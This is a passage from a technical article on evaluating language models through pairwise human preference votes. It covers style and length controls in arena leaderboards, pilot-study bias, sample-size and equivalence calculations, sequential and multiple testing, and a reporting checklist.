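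$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right),$$

where β is a model's strength, z_k is the difference between the two responses on feature k, and γ_k is the effect of that feature on votes. Before standardizing, they calculate each difference as

$$\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}.$$

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it relative. A 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between responses of 40 and 20 tokens.

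Arena's regression estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together. It uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits one for each model. A model that pads its responses therefore gets the same deduction per unit of length as one that adds useful detail.

Arena's 2024 coefficient for length was 0.249, and the other three were at most 0.031. If two models are equally strong and one response is a standard deviation longer, the longer response should win σ(0.249), or 56.2%, of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 Elo points. When Li and colleagues applied the controls, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts.

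*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. The gap between two models' default text ratings therefore predicts the win rate when their responses have similar length and formatting, which may differ from how often visitors choose each model. Arena also releases ratings without style control for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. In August 2025, it made these the default for search again because style affected votes differently there.

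Rankings also depend on which features are controlled for. In 2025, Arena tested adding controls for emoji and emotional tone. Very positive responses had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. With the added controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

### Changes in recent rankings

*RSI Arena* shows that controlling for style can nearly eliminate a model's lead. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people compared the results with NVIDIA's own assistant. NVIDIA's model led the best of the ten by 21 points in the raw ratings (1,182 to 1,161) but by only one point after style control (1,095 to 1,094). Detecting a 21-point gap takes about 2,900 head-to-head judgments, and detecting a one-point gap takes about 1.27 million. The ratings came from only 795 votes across 11 models, so neither gap is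 well established.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied a much larger sample, about 137,000 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. These are some of the larger shifts there and on Scale AI's leaderboard:

| Leaderboard | Model | Raw rank | Adjusted rank | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | Length, formatting, loading time |
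| Showdown, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | Length, formatting, loading time |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Mistral Large (2512) | 3 | 24 | Formatting |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 | Formatting |

Scale AI controlled for loading time because users watch both responses appear in real time and can see which model is slower. In the fitted model, users tended to prefer slower responses, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought.

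Zilinskas and colleagues also found that the effects of individual features overlap. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when they considered bold text alone, 19% when they controlled for other formatting, and 11% when they also controlled for length and language. Longer responses tend to contain more of all these features, so the data can't show how much each one contributes. With the full set of controls, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking.

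### Whether presentation counts as quality

The main objection to these adjustments is that users may have good reasons to prefer longer or more structured responses. Headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer, and an explanation of each step helps someone learn a method. If B improved because it now includes such explanations, adjusting for length removes part of that improvement from its score.

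The second round of *RSI Arena* provides a plausible example. After one agent received the votes on its model and trained it further, the model's median response grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its style-adjusted deficit against NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. Responses of 61 tokens may have been too short to answer many questions properly.

Without an adjustment for length and style, developers can raise a score without improving the content. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its raw AlpacaEval win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the Llama 4 Maverick model on its leaderboard had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference." The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did significantly worse. The customized version ranked lower when Arena controlled for tone and emoji, which suggests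 that presentation accounted for part of its earlier rank.

Regression can't settle this dispute, because it shows only that longer responses win more often, not why. In the worked example, B wins 64% of the time when its response is longer. The extra text might be filler that impresses judges or an example that readers need, and the votes and the adjusted win rate of 52% would be the same either way. The adjustment correctly removes a bias if the extra text is filler, but it removes three-quarters of a real improvement if the text is useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

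Adjusting for more style features doesn't solve the problem. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a more varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, but varied vocabulary may be part of good writing, so adjusting for it could hide real differences in quality. Their adjusted rankings did not clearly agree better with outside measures of capability than the raw rankings did, so they recommend publishing both side by side.

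The team's choice depends on how people will use B. If users will see its responses exactly as the judges did, the raw win rate is closer to what the team wants to know. If B's text will go into an app that strips formatting and limits length, B may lose any advantage that depends on them.

### Testing length and content separately

The team could run an experiment to answer questions that the regression leaves open. To test the effect of formatting, it could remove the headings and bold type from B's responses without changing a word, then show each judge either the original or the plain version at random. Any difference in B's win rate between the two versions, beyond what chance would explain, would come from the formatting.

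Length is harder to isolate. An editor could shorten B's responses to match A's while keeping every important point. If B's win rate then fell from 58% to 52%, it would mean that judges had valued the extra words even though they added little. The team would need about 1,440 judgments on each version to detect a drop of that size. If the editor couldn't shorten a response without removing something useful, its length was part of its content.

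The team could instead state a length in the prompt, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* recommends. Both versions would then have the same target, and judges would know how much text the user wanted. But this tests how well each version writes to a limit, which may not reflect how well it handles ordinary requests that don't specify a length.

Asking judges first which response is more accurate and then which is easier to read takes less work, because they can judge the responses the team already has. In *SocialArena* (2026), an evaluation of role-playing, annotators followed detailed criteria and justified every choice, and the longer response won only 51.05% of comparisons. But the responses were short, with a median length difference of three tokens, so the result doesn't show that the criteria prevented length bias.

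Presentation may also influence judges' answers about content. The team can check for this by showing judges two responses with identical wording, one formatted and one plain, and asking which is more accurate. If judges chose the formatted response 55% of the time, about 1,051 decisive judgments would be enough to detect the bias.

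## Planning and reporting a preference evaluation

Suppose a team developed version B to improve on version A at debugging, which makes up a fifth of users' requests, and B costs slightly more to run. Before releasing B, the team wants to know whether it is better at debugging and whether users prefer it by enough to justify the extra cost.

### From a question to a plan

The team starts by writing down the quantity it wants to estimate. Paid annotators will read responses to English requests sampled from October's traffic and say which is more helpful, and the target is the share of decisive judgments that favor B. Writing this down first fixes the prompts, the judges and the question before anyone has seen a result.

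Next, the team chooses the smallest improvement worth detecting. This number depends on what the team would do with the result, so no formula can supply it. Given B's extra cost, the team decides not to release B for a win rate below 54%, a margin of 0.04. According to *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, an explicit smallest effect of interest is the strongest basis for a sample size, even though people will disagree about what it should be.

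The team then decides to collect one vote on each new prompt, show the responses in random order, offer a tie button and divide the work equally among 100 annotators. Detecting a 4-point margin still requires 1,642 decisive judgments.

Before collecting any votes, the team also writes down which annotators it will exclude, how it will count ties, whether it will adjust for length and when it will look at the results. If it made these choices afterward, it could try several analyses until one favored B, and each attempt would add another chance of a false alarm. Such choices can affect the result more than the difference between the models does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, and the model's measured accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 23% to 57%.

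### What a pilot can and cannot tell the team

Lee recommends calculating the sample size from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, a margin of 0.06 above an even split. With that margin, the formula requires about 731 judgments.

But the 95% interval for that margin runs from about −0.08 to 0.20. The pilot is therefore compatible with a difference that about 67 judgments would detect, and also with no difference, which no number of judgments could detect. Even if the two models were equally preferred, 48% of pilots this size would show a margin of at least 0.06 in either direction.

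Suppose B's true margin is 0.04. In about a third of 50-vote pilots, B would be tied or behind, and the team might give up. In another third, the measured margin would be at least 0.08. The team would then plan for 411 judgments or fewer and have at most a 37% chance of detecting the improvement.

The error gets worse if the team also uses the pilot to decide whether to run the main study. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, explains that researchers tend to proceed when a pilot has overestimated the effect, and then use the overestimate to choose a sample that is too small. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias. If the true margin was 0.04 and the team went ahead only after a pilot margin of at least 0.06, the pilots that met this threshold would show an average margin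 of about 0.10. Planning for a margin of 0.10, the team would collect about 260 judgments, which would detect the real improvement only a quarter of the time. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* gives a similar example, in which an overestimate from a small study lowers power from the intended 80% to 19%.

Sim's more basic objection is that a pilot can at best indicate what effect a study might find, and doesn't show how large an effect must be to be worth finding. If a perfect pilot showed that B's margin was 0.01, the formula would require 26,300 judgments to detect an improvement that the team has already decided is too small to be worth finding. Planning for 0.04 gives at least 90% power for any margin of 0.04 or more. The test will often miss smaller margins, which the team has accepted.

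Lee also describes pilots as a way to screen for effect size rather than as definitive tests, and recommends reporting the smallest margin an evaluation could have detected, which is 0.23 for 50 judgments. A pilot of that size can reveal a large difference but can't distinguish a 2-point margin from a 6-point one.

Pilots are better for checking the protocol, including how long a judgment takes, whether annotators understand the question and whether code displays correctly. The team can also use a pilot to estimate the tie rate well enough for planning. If 20 of 100 pilot votes are ties, the 95% interval for the tie rate is about 12% to 28%, so the team would need between 1,870 and 2,280 votes to get 1,642 decisive ones.

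### A targeted set and a representative set

Ordinary traffic would dilute a 10-point margin on debugging to 2 points, while debugging prompts alone would miss any harm to other tasks. The team therefore uses both kinds of prompts, at the $3.25 per vote that it pays annotators:

| | Targeted set | Representative set |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Random sample of users' debugging requests | Random sample of all requests |
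| Purpose | Detect the intended change | Estimate the overall effect and catch losses |
| Smallest margin of interest | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Decisive judgments for 90% power | 263 | 1,642 |
| Votes, if a fifth are ties | 329 | 2,053 |
| Cost | $1,070 | $6,670 |

Adding the targeted set to the representative one increases the number of decisive judgments needed by only 16%. If the team would announce a success when either test was significant, it should halve the significance level for each, which raises the requirements to about 310 decisive judgments for the targeted set and 1,940 for the representative set. If B has to pass both tests before release, no correction is needed.

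About 1,310 of the representative judgments will be on requests other than debugging. That is enough to reliably detect a loss of 4.5 points across those requests, but a loss confined to a small part of them is harder to detect. A topic that makes up 5% of traffic would get about 82 judgments, enough to reliably detect only a loss of 18 points or more. If the developers suspect that B has become worse at something specific, such as translation, the team should also add a targeted set for it.

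The team can also improve the overall estimate by combining the debugging votes from both sets, then weighting debugging at 20% and everything else at 80%. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 1,800 representative judgments. This works only because the targeted prompts are a random sample of users' debugging requests, not a collection of A's recorded failures.

### No difference detected, or too small to matter

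Suppose B wins 160 of the 263 targeted judgments, or 61%. The 95% interval for its margin on debugging is 0.05 to 0.17, so the debugging work succeeded. On the representative set, B wins 850 of 1,642, or 51.8%, and the interval is −0.007 to 0.042. The team has not detected an overall difference, but this result alone doesn't show that the difference is too small to matter.

Showing that a difference is too small to matter requires an equivalence test. The team declares a range of margins that it considers unimportant, here −0.04 to 0.04, and runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for whether the margin is above −0.04 and one for whether it is below 0.04. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows 5% error on one side. The team's 90% interval is −0.003 to 0.038, so it can conclude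 that any overall difference is smaller than 4 points.

Other results would have led to other conclusions:

| Decisive judgments | B's win rate | 90% interval for the margin | 95% interval for the margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 52.0% | −0.027 to 0.067 | −0.037 to 0.077 | Inconclusive |
| 1,642 | 51.8% | −0.003 to 0.038 | −0.007 to 0.042 | Any difference is under 4 points |
| 1,642 | 52.2% | 0.002 to 0.042 | −0.002 to 0.046 | Inconclusive |
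| 1,642 | 54.0% | 0.020 to 0.060 | 0.016 to 0.064 | B is better |
| 5,000 | 52.0% | 0.008 to 0.032 | 0.006 to 0.034 | B is better, by less than 4 points |

The result in the last row is possible because a large enough sample can detect a difference too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had detectably different scores in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well inside the benchmark's equivalence range of ±10 points.

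*Simulation-based power analyses for the smallest effect size of interest* warns that a study planned around that effect can still be inconclusive. If B's true margin were 0.02, the team's 1,642 judgments would have a 37% chance of showing that B is better, a 49% chance of showing that the difference is under 4 points, and a 14% chance of showing neither. The first two conclusions would both be true, so chance would determine which one the team announced.

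An equivalence claim is affordable when two models really are equal and becomes very expensive as the true difference approaches the edge of the range. For a range of ±m and 90% power, the number of decisive judgments is about 2.71/m² if the true margin is 0. If the true margin is δ, and δ is not close to 0, it is about

$$n \approx \frac{2.14}{(m-|\delta|)^2}.$$

With the team's range of ±0.04 and a tie rate of 20%, the prices are:

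| True margin | Decisive judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,690 | $6,900 |
| 0.01 | 2,380 | $9,700 |
| 0.02 | 5,350 | $21,700 |
| 0.03 | 21,400 | $87,000 |

Narrowing the range also takes many judgments. Even when two models are equally preferred, it takes about 6,760 judgments to show that the margin is within ±0.02 and about 27,100 to show that it is within ±0.01.

Singh calculates sample sizes for the same kind of test on compressed models, but they are too small. Singh's formula is meant to give 80% power when the true difference is 0, but it gives 60% because it allows for chance error in only one direction, although error in either direction can push the interval out of the range. In Singh's main example, 80% power would take about 3,780 test questions rather than 2,730.

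Evaluators need to declare the equivalence range before they see the data. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical range stated in advance. The choice of range can decide the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that people's ratings of two models were equivalent, because the 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229 on a five-point scale, was within ±0.25. With a range of ±0.20, the same ratings would not have shown equivalence.

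*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies a range of 3 points on a 100-point scale by comparing it with the spread of scores and the usual disagreement between annotators. This comparison shows how noisy the scores are, but not whether readers would care about a 3-point difference. A better justification starts from a decision, as the team's does. Reporting results for several ranges also lets readers with other standards draw their own conclusions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) does this by reporting results for 3 and 7 points alongside its main range of 5.

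Two models that are equivalent on average can still behave differently. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model whose accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, yet on 17.7% of questions one was right and the other wrong. A and B are also close overall, but B is clearly better at debugging. The team might therefore keep A as the default and send only debugging requests to B.

### Looking at the results early

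Because votes arrive over days, the team will be tempted to keep checking them and stop as soon as B is significantly ahead. If it ran an ordinary 5% test after each fifth of the votes, it would report a false difference between equally preferred models 14% of the time. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models with 200 checks of the results. Ordinary methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false claim about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

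One solution is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter cutoff. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend this for comparing models and use Pocock's method, which applies the same cutoff at every look. With five looks, the measured win rate must be at least 2.41 standard errors from 50%, compared with 1.96 for a single test. The team would plan for up to 1,980 decisive judgments, but would need about 1,120 on average if B's margin were 0.04 and about 1,930 if there were no difference. Arviv and colleagues also describe rules for stopping when the models are clearly equivalent or when a meaningful difference has become unlikely, which would reduce the number of judgments needed when B is no better.

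Stopping early tends to exaggerate the improvement. At the first look, after about 400 judgments, B can pass only with a win rate of at least 56%, so a team that stopped there would report a margin of at least 0.06 even if the true margin were 0.04.

Another approach is to stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian version of this rule. But for win rates near 50%, the width depends almost entirely on the number of judgments. To reach a precision of 2.4 points, the team would always stop at about 1,640 judgments, so it could just as well fix that number in advance.

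Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a test that lets a team check its results any number of times without planning the checks in advance. To test for a 54% win rate for B, the team starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 1.08 for each vote for B and by 0.92 for each vote for A. If judges have no preference, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A second score tests for a preference for A in the same way. The team reports a preference if either score reaches 40, so the total false alarm rate is at most 5% however often the team checks.

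If B's true win rate is 54%, its score reaches 40 after about 1,150 judgments on average. But the team doesn't know the true win rate. If it were 52%, a bet on 54% would lose about as fast as it won, and the test might never finish. Practical versions therefore adjust the bet as judgments arrive or spread it over many possible win rates. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated a version that spreads its bets and found that it needed 1.8 to 2.3 times as many test questions on average as a fixed-size test with 80% power. A team that can decide in advance when to check the results will usually need fewer judgments if it uses planned looks instead.

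### Comparing many models

Comparing more models also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the team tests five candidates against A and none is better or worse, it has about a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which is 1% per test here. Detecting a 4-point margin then takes 2,325 judgments per candidate. Comparing all 190 pairs among 20 models takes about 3,800 judgments per pair, or 2.3 times as many as a single comparison. The correction therefore adds only moderately to the judgments needed per pair, and most of the total comes from the number of pairs.

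A team that only wants to rank models can skip many of the comparisons. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a sorting algorithm to choose which models to compare, and stop each comparison once the evidence is strong enough. They ranked models accurately with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

For leaderboards that people check constantly, Khosravi and Huo's method and *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) both control the error rate over all pairs of models and all looks at the results together. Both methods apply to benchmarks that score every model on the same questions, and Khosravi and Huo explicitly exclude pairwise votes.

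### How many published rankings have enough data

Kotawala proposes a simple measure of whether an evaluation is large enough for the difference it reports:

$$q = \frac{N}{N^*},$$

where N is the actual sample size and N* is the number needed to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power. If q is below 1, Kotawala calls the pair unresolved. In the small evaluation where B won 52% of 300 judgments, N* is about 4,910 and q is 0.06.

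Kotawala applied the measure to 40 comparisons among five models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and to the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Both measure accuracy by scoring answers against a key, so these counts don't show how many preference rankings are unresolved.

| Method | Unresolved on Open LLM Leaderboard | Unresolved on MMLU-Pro |
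|---|---|---|
| One fixed-size test per pair | 11 of 40 | 4 of 9 |
| Corrected for the number of pairs | 14 of 40 | 4 of 9 |
| Valid for continuous monitoring | 14 of 40 | 5 of 9 |
| Adjusted for questions grouped by subject | – | 6 of 9 |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the fixed-size tests resolved every gap above 5 points and no gap of 2 points or less. The subject adjustment treats MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set, so someone who cares only about those 14 doesn't need it.

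An unresolved ranking can still be correct, and the difference between the models can even be statistically significant. On one task, two models were 0.46 points apart with a p-value of 0.049, but q was only about one half. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, q adds no information beyond the p-value.

It also has the same weakness as a pilot, because N* depends on a noisy estimate of the difference. If B's true margin were exactly 0.04 and the team collected 1,642 judgments, q would still fall below 1 about a third of the time. Calculating N* from the smallest difference of interest, which Kotawala's formula also allows, is better for planning. For 300 judgments, a 4-point margin and 90% power, the ratio is then 300/1,642, or 0.18, regardless of the votes.

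### What to report

As Anand's audit showed, papers often leave out what readers need to check a result. Singh and Kotawala both propose short checklists for accuracy benchmarks. Adapted to preference votes, with some additions, a report should state:

- the target quantity, including where the prompts came from, who judged them and what question they answered
- the exact model versions and settings, and the version of any automated judge
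- the smallest difference of interest, the reason for choosing it and the sample size it required
- the numbers of prompts, judges, wins for each model and ties
- the win rate with a confidence interval that accounts for repeated prompts and judges
- the equivalence range and test result, if the report claims that two models are equally good
- how many times the evaluators looked at the data, how many comparisons they made and how they corrected for both
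- any analysis they chose after seeing votes
- where readers can find the individual votes
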